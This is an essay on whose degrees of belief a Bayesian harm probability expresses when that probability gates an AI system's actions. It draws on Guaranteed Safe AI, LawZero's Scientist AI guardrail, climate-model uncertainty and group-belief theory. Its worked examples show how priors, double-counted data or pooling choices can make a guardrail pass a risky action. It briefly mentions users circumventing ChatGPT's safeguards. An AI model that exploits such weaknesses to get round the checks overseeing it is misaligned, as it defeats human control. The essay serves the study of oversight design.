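# Whose Degrees of Belief Does a Machine-Computed Harm Probability Express?

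## What is a machine-computed harm probability, and why ask whose it is?

A machine-computed harm probability is the probability, computed by a program, that an AI system or an action it proposes will cause a harm people have specified in advance. In several proposals for safe AI, a second program compares this probability with a threshold and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The probability is computed by Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. On the usual reading of this method, a probability is a degree of belief, and a degree of belief has to be somebody's. Yet the people who build and run the program may not believe the number it returns, or may have no opinion that precise.

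### Credence, prior, likelihood, posterior

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks it will probably not rain but would not be surprised if it did.

Bayesian inference starts from a set of competing theories and needs two ingredients. The *prior* consists of the probabilities that the theories have before anyone takes the data into account. The *likelihood* is the probability that a theory gives to the data people actually observed. If the observations were almost bound to happen on a theory, its likelihood is high; if they would have been a freak occurrence, its likelihood is low. To get the *posterior*, one multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For a theory T and data D:

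P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Here the rescaling is division by P(D), the average of all the likelihoods weighted by the priors. To get the posterior probability of an event, we average its probability under each theory, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. This average is the harm probability when the event is a specified harm and the theories predict what will follow from a given action in a given context.

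The rule turns old probabilities into new ones, but it does not supply the prior, or starting probabilities. The axioms of probability do not determine the prior either, except in trivial cases.

### Why a probability is supposed to belong to someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability. The first is the degree to which evidence objectively supports a claim. The second is a physical feature of things such as radium atoms, which exists regardless of what anyone thinks. The third, the subjective reading, is an agent's degree of confidence. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* traces the subjective reading to Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, who proposed it independently in the 1920s. It describes probability in this sense as your private assessment of how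 likely an event is, given the evidence you have.

De Finetti defined the idea in terms of bets. Roughly, your probability for an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. He specified that this is the probability "according to the individual considered". The definition also gives a reason to obey the probability axioms. Suppose you give probability 0.3 to each of two events that cannot both happen, but only 0.5 to the claim that one or the other will. A bettor can sell you the two separate bets for 0.6 and buy the combined bet from you for 0.5. The payoffs cancel whatever happens, so you are certain to lose 0.1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

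Ramsey also proposed measuring credence through preferences. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth 30, 100 and 0 to you, and you are indifferent between having A for sure and a gamble that yields B if some claim X is true and C if it is false. Your credence in X is then 0.3, because weighting B by 0.3 makes the gamble worth 30, the same as A. The American statistician Leonard Savage took a similar route in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his result, if an agent's preferences among options satisfy certain consistency axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a scale of utilities.

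In his 1929 postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his earlier essay and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. That theory still assumes somebody who acts. All of these accounts of subjective probability begin with an agent who has betting prices or preferences, and their definitions don't apply without one.

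Orthodox Bayesians in de Finetti's style are also very permissive about the prior. They ask only that credences obey the probability axioms and that people update by conditioning, which means that when they become certain of some evidence, they adopt the probabilities they previously had conditional on it. Two people with different priors can therefore see the same data and end up with different posteriors without either making a mistake. This is perhaps tolerable for private opinions, but it becomes awkward when one of the posteriors determines what a machine does.

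### Putting a computed probability in charge

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a family of approaches in which developers would have to back an AI system with a quantitative guarantee, not just test results. They argue that testing can miss problems. They note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The guarantee they propose needs three components.

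- A *world model* predicts what will follow from the system's outputs. It can be a single theory or a weighted set of theories.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks the system against the specification and delivers a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a small example of how possible errors in that model reduce confidence in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the system behaves safely for n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n that it will do so in the real world. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is about 90%. But ε is itself a probability that someone has to supply.

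The way people build a world model greatly affects how plausible it is that anyone believes it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building one. Engineers can write a model by hand where the environment is well understood, as they have done for aircraft controllers, and they may well believe what they wrote. A hand-written model may not be accurate enough for systems that deal with human users or the world economy. One alternative is to have a machine learn a distribution over causal theories from data, using approximate Bayesian inference. People can check whether the distribution gives enough weight to theories from the scientific literature, but nobody need have examined all of it.

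LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since worked out a design of this Bayesian kind, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which works in stages and is intended to predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

The first stage rewrites raw sources as statements that are definitely true or false. Direct measurements, computation outputs and proven results go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody made a claim. For instance, the data include the fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but the acceleration itself remains an open hypothesis.

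The designers next choose a prior over causal models, which can be thought of as computer programs that specify how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be broad and neutral, and suggest one that favours models with shorter descriptions. Given the prior and the dataset, Bayes' rule determines a single posterior over everything the system can express, called the *target posterior*. It fixes a definite answer to a question about harm, but nobody has calculated that answer, and in general nobody can, because exact Bayesian inference over so many theories is intractable.

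So the developers train a neural network to approximate the target posterior. The training objective reaches zero only when the network's answers match that posterior on every query.

Finally, a *guardrail* uses the network's estimates to decide whether to block an output. For each candidate answer or action, the network estimates the probability of the specified harm if the system goes ahead and the probability if it holds back. The guardrail blocks the output if going ahead would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by at least a set margin. The whole design is still a specification. For the rewriting of sources, in particular, Bengio and colleagues state requirements but do not supply a finished algorithm.

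The paper states explicitly that its safety argument is relative to the target posterior, not to an omniscient ground truth. Its definition of a dangerous network also uses the target posterior to measure how much harm deploying the network would add. The posterior can be wrong if there are too few data, the theories are badly specified or the prior is bad, and the theorems do not establish whether it recognises the hazards that matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, likewise calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

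The number can therefore be wrong in two ways. The network may not match the target posterior, which more computation should help with. Even if the network matches it exactly, the target may be a poor guide to the world, and more computation won't fix that.

### A worked example

An example with only two theories shows how much the harm probability depends on the prior. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action. Theory S (for "safe") gives harm a probability of 1 in a million, and theory R (for "risky") gives it 1 in 100. The guardrail blocks the action if the harm probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

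The data favour S by 50 to 1, meaning that they are fifty times as probable if S is true as if R is true. A record of about 390 earlier actions of the same kind, all harmless, would have roughly this effect. Such a record is almost certain if S is true, but if R is true and the outcomes are independent, its probability is 0.99^390, or about 0.02.

Now give R a prior of 0.1. The odds of R against S start at 1 to 9, and the data push them down to 1 to 450, so the posterior probability of R is 1/451. The harm probability is

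(1/451 × 1/100) + (450/451 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.000023,

or about 2.3 in 100,000. The action passes. Here is the same calculation with two other priors:

| Prior on R | Posterior on R | Harm probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1.2 in a million | pass |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 450 | about 2.3 in 100,000 | pass |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 51 | about 2.0 in 10,000 | fail |

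Every row uses the same data and arithmetic, so the verdict depends on the prior. The action is blocked if someone's prior for R is above one third and allowed if it is lower.

Another seventy harmless actions would bring even the person who started at 0.5 under the threshold. But this requires a long run of comparable trials, and it's hard to see where those would come from for the harms that worry people most, such as an AI system escaping human control.

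The example simplifies the LawZero design in one respect, because that guardrail uses the rise in the log-odds of harm rather than the raw probability. The rise also depends on the prior, since both probabilities that the guardrail compares approximate values of the same target posterior.

Under de Finetti's definition, a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000 is yours if you would regard about 23 dollars as the fair price of a bet that pays a million dollars if the harm occurs (assuming, for simplicity, that a dollar is worth the same to you however many you have). With a prior of 0.5 the fair price would be about 197 dollars, and with a prior of 0.001 it would be about 1 dollar and 20 cents. The program can print any of these figures even if nobody would trade at that price.

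### Believing, authoring and answering

To ask whose number it is can mean at least three things.

To *believe* the number is to have it as one's own credence, so that one would trade at that price and plan accordingly.

A person has *authored* a harm probability if they chose something that went into the calculation, such as the data, the range of theories, the prior or the definition of the harm. Choosing the threshold also counts, although the threshold affects the verdict and not the probability.

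To *answer for* the number is to have to justify relying on it if asked, and to face the consequences if the action does harm after all.

The person who chooses the inputs to a harm probability, the person who believes it, and the person who must answer for it may all be different. A designer might adopt a general rule that gives shorter theories more weight, and the rule might happen to give theory R a prior of 0.1. She has authored the 0.1, in a sense, but she may never have seen it, and if someone described R to her she might think it as likely as not. Her own credence in harm would then be nearly nine times what the machine reports. The official who approves the system may have chosen none of the inputs and still have to answer for the result. A user who trusts the system may adopt its number as her own opinion, though she played no part in producing it and owes nobody an explanation.

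Both proposals discuss who authors a harm probability and who answers for it. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of the harmful event as a normative decision that humans should make, and they leave the acceptable level of residual risk to the designer. Dalrymple and colleagues write that one purpose of a world model is to make the designers' assumptions explicit. They also hold that above some level of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety, and that collective deliberation should ideally set the criteria for acceptable risk. But their definition of a guaranteed safe system does not require any of these people to hold the resulting probability as their own credence.

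There are five candidates for the owner of the number:

- **The developers**, who chose the theories, the data and the prior, or the rules that produced them.
- **The certifying institution**, a regulator or standards body that accepts the number as a basis for letting the system operate.
- **An idealized agent**, an imaginary reasoner who starts from the stated prior, learns exactly the data in the dataset and calculates without error.
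- **The machine itself.** Bengio, in LawZero's announcement, describes a system that tries to "report its beliefs honestly", a phrase that, if one takes it literally, credits the system with beliefs to report.
- **Nobody.** On this answer the number is the output of a calculation and expresses no one's opinion at all.

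## Do the developers believe the number their model produces?

The case for thinking that the developers believe the number is that they chose the inputs to Bayes' rule, and the posterior follows from those inputs by arithmetic. If a developer really has a credence of 0.1 in theory R and thinks the record of harmless actions is fifty times likelier under S, then 2.3 in 100,000 is what her opinions amount to. Even if the figure surprises her, she can't disown it, just as a mathematician who accepts some axioms can't disown a theorem because she failed to foresee it.

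The view that developers believe their model's number is quite convincing for a small model. Rougier and Crucifix (2012), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, argue that a scientist can own a simple model, such as one of the glacial cycles, together with the judgements that follow from it. She can write the code herself and check it for mistakes, and it runs fast enough for her to try many settings. They also suggest asking anyone who offers a probability whether they would bet at the corresponding odds. Someone who built the two-theory example herself, and chose 0.1 because that was her opinion, ought to say yes.

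The argument depends on a condition, though. The posterior expresses the developers' credence only if the prior and the likelihood do.

### Inputs chosen for convenience

Developers of large models often don't believe the number their model produces. Williamson and Goldstein (2015) acknowledge this about their own statistical work in *Posterior Belief Assessment*. They used NEMO, a computer simulation of the global ocean, to estimate the real ocean's temperature at a depth where they pretended to have no measurements. NEMO takes about seven and a half hours on a supercomputer to simulate 30 years, so they ran it at 400 settings and fitted an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts NEMO's output at untried settings. They then added one term for the gap between NEMO at its best settings and the real ocean, and another for measurement error.

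Every part of this needed a probability distribution, and Williamson and Goldstein say they don't believe all the ones they chose. They assumed the emulator's errors behave the same way across all settings, largely because this makes the computation easier. They treated the gap between simulation and ocean as independent of the simulation, which implies that the ocean violates the equations of fluid motion. For one parameter they used a gamma distribution, though a lognormal would have worked as well. Asking an expert for better inputs helps only to a limited extent, because the usual methods elicit opinions about one quantity at a time, and many of the quantities are too abstract for anyone to have an opinion about.

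This would matter less if developers could tell in advance which convenient choices were harmless. In the worked example, theory R gives harm a probability of 1 in 100, the kind of round number people pick without much thought. If the developer had picked 1 in 400 instead, and kept the prior of 0.1 and the record of 390 harmless actions, the harm probability would have risen from 2.3 in 100,000 to about 1.01 in 10,000, and the guardrail would have blocked the action. The harm probability rises even though R now describes a less dangerous world, because the record is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 100 but weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 400. R's posterior is therefore about 4% instead of 0.2%. Picking 1 in 50 would have lowered the harm probability to about 1.8 in a million.

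That is the effect of one number in a model with two theories. A developer who chose thousands of such numbers has little idea what they jointly imply, and if she finds the result unbelievable, she may reasonably conclude that one of her inputs was wrong. She differs from the mathematician because she never accepted her inputs as firmly as a mathematician accepts axioms.

### Many authors, each with a part

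A climate model may also have hundreds of developers who worked decades apart. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, describe global climate models with several million lines of code, some of it in modules that several research centres share. On one of the two interpretations they offer, such a model is an aggregate of expert judgements, the result of a long history of decisions about how to represent the climate.

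The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks a scientist who uses the model could not correct for those decisions and arrive at her own credence. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker explains his argument that she would have to judge how every methodological choice in the model ought to affect her belief, even though other people made many of the choices and the effect of each depends on the rest. Parker disputes how far social values shaped the choices and points to pragmatic reasons that are just as plausible. For example, a team may add one physical process before another because it already has the code, and that choice doesn't express an opinion about the climate.

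Some inputs are mistakes. Rougier and Crucifix note that scientists often run a simulator through a loose collection of poorly documented, single-use scripts, and that it is easy to load the wrong file. They conclude that no single climate scientist can own something as complex as a large simulator.

The developers of a system like LawZero's Scientist AI would probably divide the work too. One group might write the rules for turning sources into statements, another might choose the prior over causal models, and a third might train the network. Each group could defend its own part without having a view about the harm probability of a particular action. Developers can also agree on an input without believing it. If three developers have priors of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 for theory R and settle on 0.1 as a compromise, only one of them believes the number they all agreed to use.

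A developer who trusts her colleagues could still adopt the machine's number as her own credence. People often accept colleagues' work on trust, and Rougier and Crucifix define a person's expert as someone whose judgements that person accepts as her own. I see no reason to think such deference irrational when the trust is well founded. But it gives the developers no special claim to the number, since a well-informed outsider could defer to the machine in the same way.

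### When a language model writes the inputs

A developer who has no opinion about a prior can also ask a language model for one. She can describe the quantity in words and request a distribution, or tell the language model to answer as a panel of specialists and then average the answers. She is still an author of the result, because she chose the language model, the wording and the averaging rule, but she didn't choose the 0.1. If she checks the answer against what she knows about theory R and agrees with it, the prior becomes her own, as it would if she had found it in a textbook. If her model has thousands of parameters, she is unlikely to read all the priors.

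A simulated panel resembles the sessions in which facilitators elicit probabilities from human experts. Rougier and Crucifix write that these sessions typically last several days, and that much of the effort goes into exposing conditions the experts had left unstated. Afterward there are people who can vouch for the figures, whereas a simulated panel leaves nobody who can. Ten simulated engineers who agree on 0.1 also shouldn't count as ten opinions, because one network produced all the answers. Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem. Jebeile and Crucifix report the worry that models with shared code and traditions may also share errors.

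The language model may also have trained on the data the developer is about to use. If the prior already reflects those data, updating on them counts them twice. For the person who starts at 0.5 for theory R, counting the 390 harmless actions twice cuts the harm probability from about 2 in 10,000 to about 5 in a million, and the action passes. Nobody who knew the data had been counted twice would accept the lower figure as their own degree of belief.

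### Ownership and justification

Climate scientists faced the question of whose probabilities these are when they began converting the spread of results from several models into probabilities. In *Whose Probabilities?*, Wendy Parker (2010) takes a middle position in the dispute over this practice and sets out requirements she calls ownership, justification and robustness. Ownership means that those who offer a probability regard it as expressing their own uncertainty. Justification means that they have good reasons for it. Robustness, in the usual sense of the word, means that the result would not change much under other reasonable modelling choices. The harm probability can fail this last requirement, as the change from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400 has already shown.

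A harm probability can be a developer's own degree of belief even if she has little justification for it. She might give each theory a starting probability of 0.5 merely because there are two on the list, and then sincerely bet and plan on a harm probability of 2 in 10,000.

In her later paper, Parker observes that climate experts sometimes offer estimates they are "not willing to fully own". She suggests they do this because methods for producing precise probabilities are available and familiar, while those for producing coarser estimates from expert judgement are undeveloped and may look less rigorous. Yet nobody understands the climate well enough to justify assigning a hypothesis a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39.

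The experts' own judgements can differ noticeably from the computed ones. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a range of warming for each emissions scenario, from 40% below the average model projection to 60% above it. It called these ranges "likely", meaning a probability of at least 0.66. Parker points out that they were quite often wider than the ranges to which individual studies had assigned a probability of 0.90, even though the experts expressed less confidence in them.

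Parker prefers coarser estimates in such cases, because people can justify them and because small changes to the models affect them less. Coarser estimates work well for global temperature but don't help much with a guardrail. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. The threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so a developer who can honestly say that harm is exceptionally unlikely has not yet said whether the action should pass. Parker also quotes a 2009 report by Murphy and colleagues that advised users to rely on its probability distributions between the 10% and 90% levels but not outside them, which is entirely where a guardrail against rare harms works.

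### From the machine's number to the developer's own

Williamson and Goldstein accept that analysts don't believe their specifications, and ask what analysts can still learn about their own uncertainty from an analysis. They treat the output as evidence, rather like a reading from an instrument that one only partly trusts.

They begin with expectations instead of full probability distributions, because a person can state a few expectations without having an opinion about everything else. They follow de Finetti in defining your expectation of an unknown quantity X as the number c you would choose if your penalty were (X − c)². If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, your expectation of X is your probability for the event.

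Williamson and Goldstein also distinguish conditional probabilities from posterior judgements. A conditional probability concerns a bet that both sides call off unless some condition is met, while a posterior judgement is what you actually think once you have seen that the condition is met. Orthodox Bayesians require your posterior judgement to equal your conditional probability. Williamson and Goldstein regard this as a simplified model of how people learn, because by the time the data arrive, you may have learned other things or thought harder about the problem. So on their view, even a developer who believed all her inputs would not have to adopt the machine's posterior.

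They connect the two with a principle called *temporal sure preference*. If you are sure now that at some later time t you will prefer penalty A to penalty B, you should not prefer B to A now. This is a weak requirement, since people are rarely sure of their future preferences. At time t, you will prefer your actual judgement about a quantity y, written P_t(y), to any other estimate you have seen by then, including the machine's. So you must expect now that its squared error will be no larger than the machine's. It also follows that your remaining error, y − P_t(y), has an expected value of zero and no correlation with anything you will have seen by t.

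You can't have P_t(y) in advance, but you can try to get closer to it. Suppose you run the original analysis and several alternatives that you would also have found reasonable, and collect their answers in a list G. Williamson and Goldstein define the *posterior belief assessment* as

E_G[y] = E[y] + Cov[y,G] Var[G]^-1 (G − E[G])

Here E[y] is your expectation of y before you see the analyses, and E[G] is what you expect them to return. The difference G − E[G] is how far they surprised you. The covariance and variance terms determine how much you should revise your expectation of y in response, which is a lot if you think the analyses track y closely and very little if you think they are mostly noise.

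By Theorem 1, E_G[y] is at least as close as the original analysis to both the true value of y and P_t(y), where closeness is measured by expected squared error. E_G[y] has the smallest expected squared error of all the estimates you can make by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the analyses. The original analysis is one of those estimates (weight 1 on itself and 0 on the others), so it can't be closer to y. Temporal sure preference lets you split the expected squared error of either estimate into the error that P_t(y) will have and the estimate's distance from P_t(y). The first part is the same for both estimates, so the original analysis can't be closer to P_t(y) either.

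All the expectations in the theorem are the analyst's. The theorem implies that she should expect to do better by her own judgment, but it doesn't show that her judgment is good. Its advantage over averaging the models is that she doesn't have to assign each model a probability of being true, which would be awkward when she is fairly sure that none of them is.

### What the ocean application found

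Infinitely many alternative analyses of the ocean were possible. Williamson and Goldstein sorted them into six classes, according to the kind of emulator and how far NEMO might differ from the real ocean, and treated the analyses within a class as interchangeable. They ran 72 analyses. To find out how the 72 results relate to the true temperature, they generated 13,000 artificial pairs of temperatures and measurements and repeated all 72 analyses on each pair, in a shortened form. A cluster of computers at Durham University finished these 936,000 analyses within a day.

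The original analysis estimated a temperature of 2.951°C at about 1,405 metres. The posterior belief assessment estimated 2.921°C, less than one standard deviation away, and reduced the uncertainty, measured as variance, by at least 14%. Here, a specification that its authors didn't believe gave nearly the same temperature as the more careful procedure.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what anyone believed about the ocean. Williamson and Goldstein had no oceanographer available, so they drew the artificial temperatures from their own statistical models, which they had declined to believe. They describe the application as illustrative and say that for a real decision they would prefer to ask an expert directly for the expectation and variance of the temperature.

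### The same method applied to a harm probability

For the guardrail, let y be 1 if the proposed action causes the harm and 0 otherwise. Take the simplest case, with one analysis, so that G is the single number the machine returns and the covariance and variance terms reduce to a slope. Suppose that before seeing the output the developer puts the probability of harm at 3 in 10,000 and expects the machine to return 2 in 10,000, because she suspects that it runs a little low. Suppose also that the slope is 0.5, meaning that she moves half as far as the machine surprises her. The machine returns 2.3 in 100,000. Then

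E_G[y] = 0.0003 + 0.5 × (0.000023 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.00021,

or about 2.1 in 10,000. This is the number she can own, and it is more than twice the threshold. The machine's figure would let the action through and hers would block it.

No output could have changed her verdict. If the machine had returned exactly zero, her probability of harm would still have been 2 in 10,000. Given the output it did return, she would have needed a slope of at least 1.13 to let the action pass, which means revising her probability by more than the difference between that output and the one she expected.

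Her starting opinion matters just as much. If she had started at 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000 and kept everything else the same, she would have finished at about 6 in 100,000 and the action would have passed. Very few people could justify choosing one of those figures over the other as their unaided opinion. Parker's doubt about telling 0.37 from 0.38 applies even more to probabilities this small.

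### Is squared error the right measure for rare harms?

Theorem 1 guarantees closeness in squared error, but when probabilities are very small, the differences that matter barely change squared error. Suppose the developer's considered judgement is 3 in 10,000 but she reports 2.3 in 100,000, understating the risk by a factor of 13. Her expected penalty rises by only about 8 in 100 million, roughly as much as if she had reported 50.03% when she meant 50%. On the log-odds scale that Bengio and colleagues use for their guardrail, the first error is about 2.6 and the second about 0.001.

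The theorem remains true, but an estimate that is closer in the theorem's sense can still be wrong by a factor of ten. The formula can even give a negative number. With a slope of 2 and the other figures unchanged, the developer's probability of harm would be about −5 in 100,000. She can conclude from this that a straight-line adjustment doesn't suit the problem, but she still has no probability to use.

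One possible fix is to apply the method to the logarithm of the rate of harm across many similar actions, which would penalize a tenfold error equally whether the rate is high or low. For the gravest harms, however, there may be no such group of similar actions.

This method is also hard to scale. Williamson and Goldstein worked on a single temperature, which requires only a few expectations, and an expert can reasonably spend a day thinking about them. A guardrail has to check every output the system proposes, and no developer can supply a considered E[y], E[G] and slope for each one. She would have to write a program to supply them, and we could then ask whether she believes the numbers that program returns.

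## Can a certifying institution hold the probability?

A certifying institution has some advantages over a developer. It can assign a whole team to the question and consult experts who disagree, and its verdict stands after the people who reached it have left. People also talk as if institutions had opinions, saying that a regulator thinks a drug is safe or doubts that a dam will hold. If an agency lets an AI system operate based on a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000, the number may be the agency's degree of belief, even if it is nobody else's. Whether the agency literally holds that belief depends on what it takes for an institution, as distinct from its members, to believe something.

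### Group belief

On the *summative* view, a group believes a claim if all or most of its members do. This works acceptably for broad claims but badly for precise numbers. Suppose an agency has two assessors who both accept the theories and the record of harmless actions in the worked example, but whose priors for theory R are 0.1 and 0.5. After seeing the record, they put the probability of harm at 2.3 in 100,000 and 2.0 in 10,000. They disagree about the number and even about which side of the threshold it falls on, so on the summative view the agency has no credence about harm.

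The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued since the late 1980s that a group believes a claim when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body, even if they don't believe it privately. They commit to speaking and acting in the group's name as a single believer would, and none of them can withdraw from this alone. Gilbert points out that if a committee member contradicts the agreed position without saying she is speaking for herself, her colleagues have grounds to rebuke her. On this view, the two assessors could settle on a figure between their own and so give the agency a belief that neither of them has.

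Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it represents the world, has aims and acts on both, and they think a well-organised group can do this. But it can't do so just by taking a majority vote on every claim. Imagine a board that approves a system only if it finds that the harm probability is below the threshold and that the specified harm covers the dangers that matter. Ahmed accepts both findings, Beth accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. Each finding has a two-to-one majority, but only Ahmed accepts both, so a majority opposes approval. To be consistent, the board must go against the majority on at least one of these questions. If it votes on the findings and derives its decision from them, it will approve a system that two of its three members would reject. Similarly,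 an agency that settles a prior and a likelihood and then derives a harm probability may arrive at one that most of its members would reject.

Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that joint commitment makes group belief too easy to acquire. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking kills but agree on the position that it is safe. If that agreement were enough for belief, the company would believe that smoking is safe and would be sincere in telling the public so, yet this is a clear case of a group lie. A defender of Gilbert can reply that the directors have committed themselves only to *saying* that smoking is safe, since they presumably still plan for lawsuits as if it kills. Lackey's own account requires that a significant share of the members with decision-making authority believe the claim, and that their grounds for it fit together.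 By that standard, a figure halfway between the two assessors' opinions is not the agency's belief, even if they arrived at it honestly.

### Acceptance without belief

An honest compromise looks more like acceptance than belief, a distinction L. Jonathan Cohen draws in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). You believe a claim, in his sense, if you are disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. You *accept* it if you adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not you feel that it is true. Unlike belief, acceptance can be chosen at will. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it.

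The same distinction appears in the literature on combining probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, ask whether a group's collective probabilities should be a consensus or a compromise. In a consensus, every member adopts the collective opinion as their own. In a compromise, which is very close to acceptance in Cohen's sense, members keep their own opinions and use the collective one only when they represent the group or act on its behalf.

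Acceptance seems to fit agencies' practice rather well. An agency can use 2.3 in 100,000 when deciding on a licence while its emergency planners assume the harm will happen. A person with a credence of 2.3 in 100,000 has it for both purposes. Cohen also held that accepting premises commits you to accepting whatever you can see follows from them. An agency that accepts the inputs to a harm probability is therefore committed to the result, just as a developer who believes them is.

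For the same reason, the agency should accept a claim about the probability of harm, not the claim that there will be none. If it accepts, for each of 10,000 actions, that the action will be harmless, it is committed to accepting that all of them will be. In the worked example, with a prior of 0.1, the probability that at least one of them does harm is about 1.2%.

Acceptance is not quite enough for certification, because people can accept almost anything for the sake of argument, and an agency that certifies a system tells others that they may rely on it. The agency's staff must also believe some ordinary things about the assessment: that the record is genuine, that someone considered the serious alternatives, and that they know of no flaw that would change the verdict. People can believe these things without having an exact credence in harm. If both assessors privately thought the risk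 was 2 in 10,000 but agreed to publish 2 in 100,000 because a minister wanted the system running, these beliefs would be missing.

The assessor with the prior of 0.5 is a harder case, because she honestly thinks that the guardrail should block the action. I think she can still sign a certificate that presents the agreed figure as the outcome of a stated procedure, provided she regards her colleague's prior as reasonable. She could not honestly sign one that said both assessors believed the figure. (Whether signing exposes the agency to legal liability is a separate matter.)

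### Two assessors, one number

The assessors still need a procedure. The obvious one is *linear pooling*, which means averaging their opinions, with more weight given to any who are more competent. With equal weights, the priors of 0.1 and 0.5 average to 0.3. Updating on the record then gives a harm probability of about 0.86 in 10,000, and the action passes. But the assessors could equally well update first and then average their harm probabilities. That gives about 1.1 in 10,000, and the action fails.

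| Procedure | Harm probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average the priors, then update | about 8.6 in 100,000 | pass |
| Update, then average | about 1.1 in 10,000 | fail |
| Pool geometrically, in either order | about 6.7 in 100,000 | pass |

The two kinds of averaging give different results because they weight the assessors differently. Both assessors count equally if they average their probabilities after updating. If they average before updating, the update gives more weight to the assessor who gave the data the higher probability. The assessor with a prior of 0.1 gave a harmless record a probability of about 0.90, while her colleague gave it about 0.51, so averaging first in effect weights their final harm probabilities 64% and 36%.

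Dietrich and List warn that people could exploit this by choosing when to disclose information. A developer who wanted the system to pass would get the agency to agree on a prior before it saw the record of 390 harmless actions, while an opponent of the system would circulate that record first.

There is still a good case for averaging. Suppose the group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group must adopt any complete set of opinions that all its members share. If there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, is the only method that meets both conditions, by a theorem that Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. The first condition also prevents whoever sets the agenda from shifting the result by adding or removing other events. One drawback is that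 each person's weight must be the same for every event. An agency can't give its virologist extra weight on pandemics and its network engineer extra weight on cyberattacks, because the results might violate the rules of probability.

*Geometric pooling* solves the order problem. For each possibility, the assessors multiply their probabilities and take the square root, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Priors of 0.1 and 0.5 give √0.05 for R and √0.45 for S, a ratio of 1:3, so the pooled prior for R is 0.25. Updating on the record then lowers the odds of R from 1:3 to 1:150. If the assessors update first, their odds are 1:450 and 1:50, whose geometric average is also 1:150.

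Under geometric pooling, the group's probability for an event does not depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, and this can be dangerous. Suppose a cyberattack or a laboratory leak could cause harm, but not both. One assessor gives the cyberattack a probability of 1.9 in 10,000 and the leak 1 in a million, and the other reverses these figures. Both put the probability of harm at about 1.9 in 10,000, and both would block the action. Geometric pooling gives each route a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000, so the pooled probability of harm is only about 2.8 in 100,000 and the action would be allowed. Linear pooling would have left it at 1.9 in 10,000. For a safety agency, this is arguably a worse defect than sensitivity to the order of steps.

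Dietrich and List defend geometric pooling only when everyone has the same information. Suppose both assessors have a prior of 0.5 and each has watched a different set of 390 harmless actions. Each arrives at a harm probability of 2.0 in 10,000, and a geometric average gives the same figure. Yet together they have seen 780 harmless actions, which should lower the probability to about 5 in a million. *Multiplicative pooling* gives this lower figure because it multiplies the assessors' probabilities for each theory and rescales the results, without taking a root. (If their shared prior were not 0.5, the method would need a correction to avoid counting the prior twice.) But if both had watched the same 390 actions, multiplying would count the evidence twice. An agency therefore has to know what each assessor has seen, as well as what each believes, to choose a method.

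### When the assessors also disagree about the stakes

The assessors may differ about how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose both value the action's benefit at 1. One puts the probability of harm at 2.3 in 100,000 and considers the harm 30,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. The other puts the probability at 2.0 in 10,000 and considers the harm 4,000 times as bad. Their expected losses are about 0.70 and 0.79, both less than the benefit, so both would allow the action. A compromise agent that averages their probabilities and valuations would put the probability at 1.1 in 10,000 and consider the harm 17,000 times as bad, for an expected loss of about 1.9. It would therefore block the action, even though both assessors would allow it.

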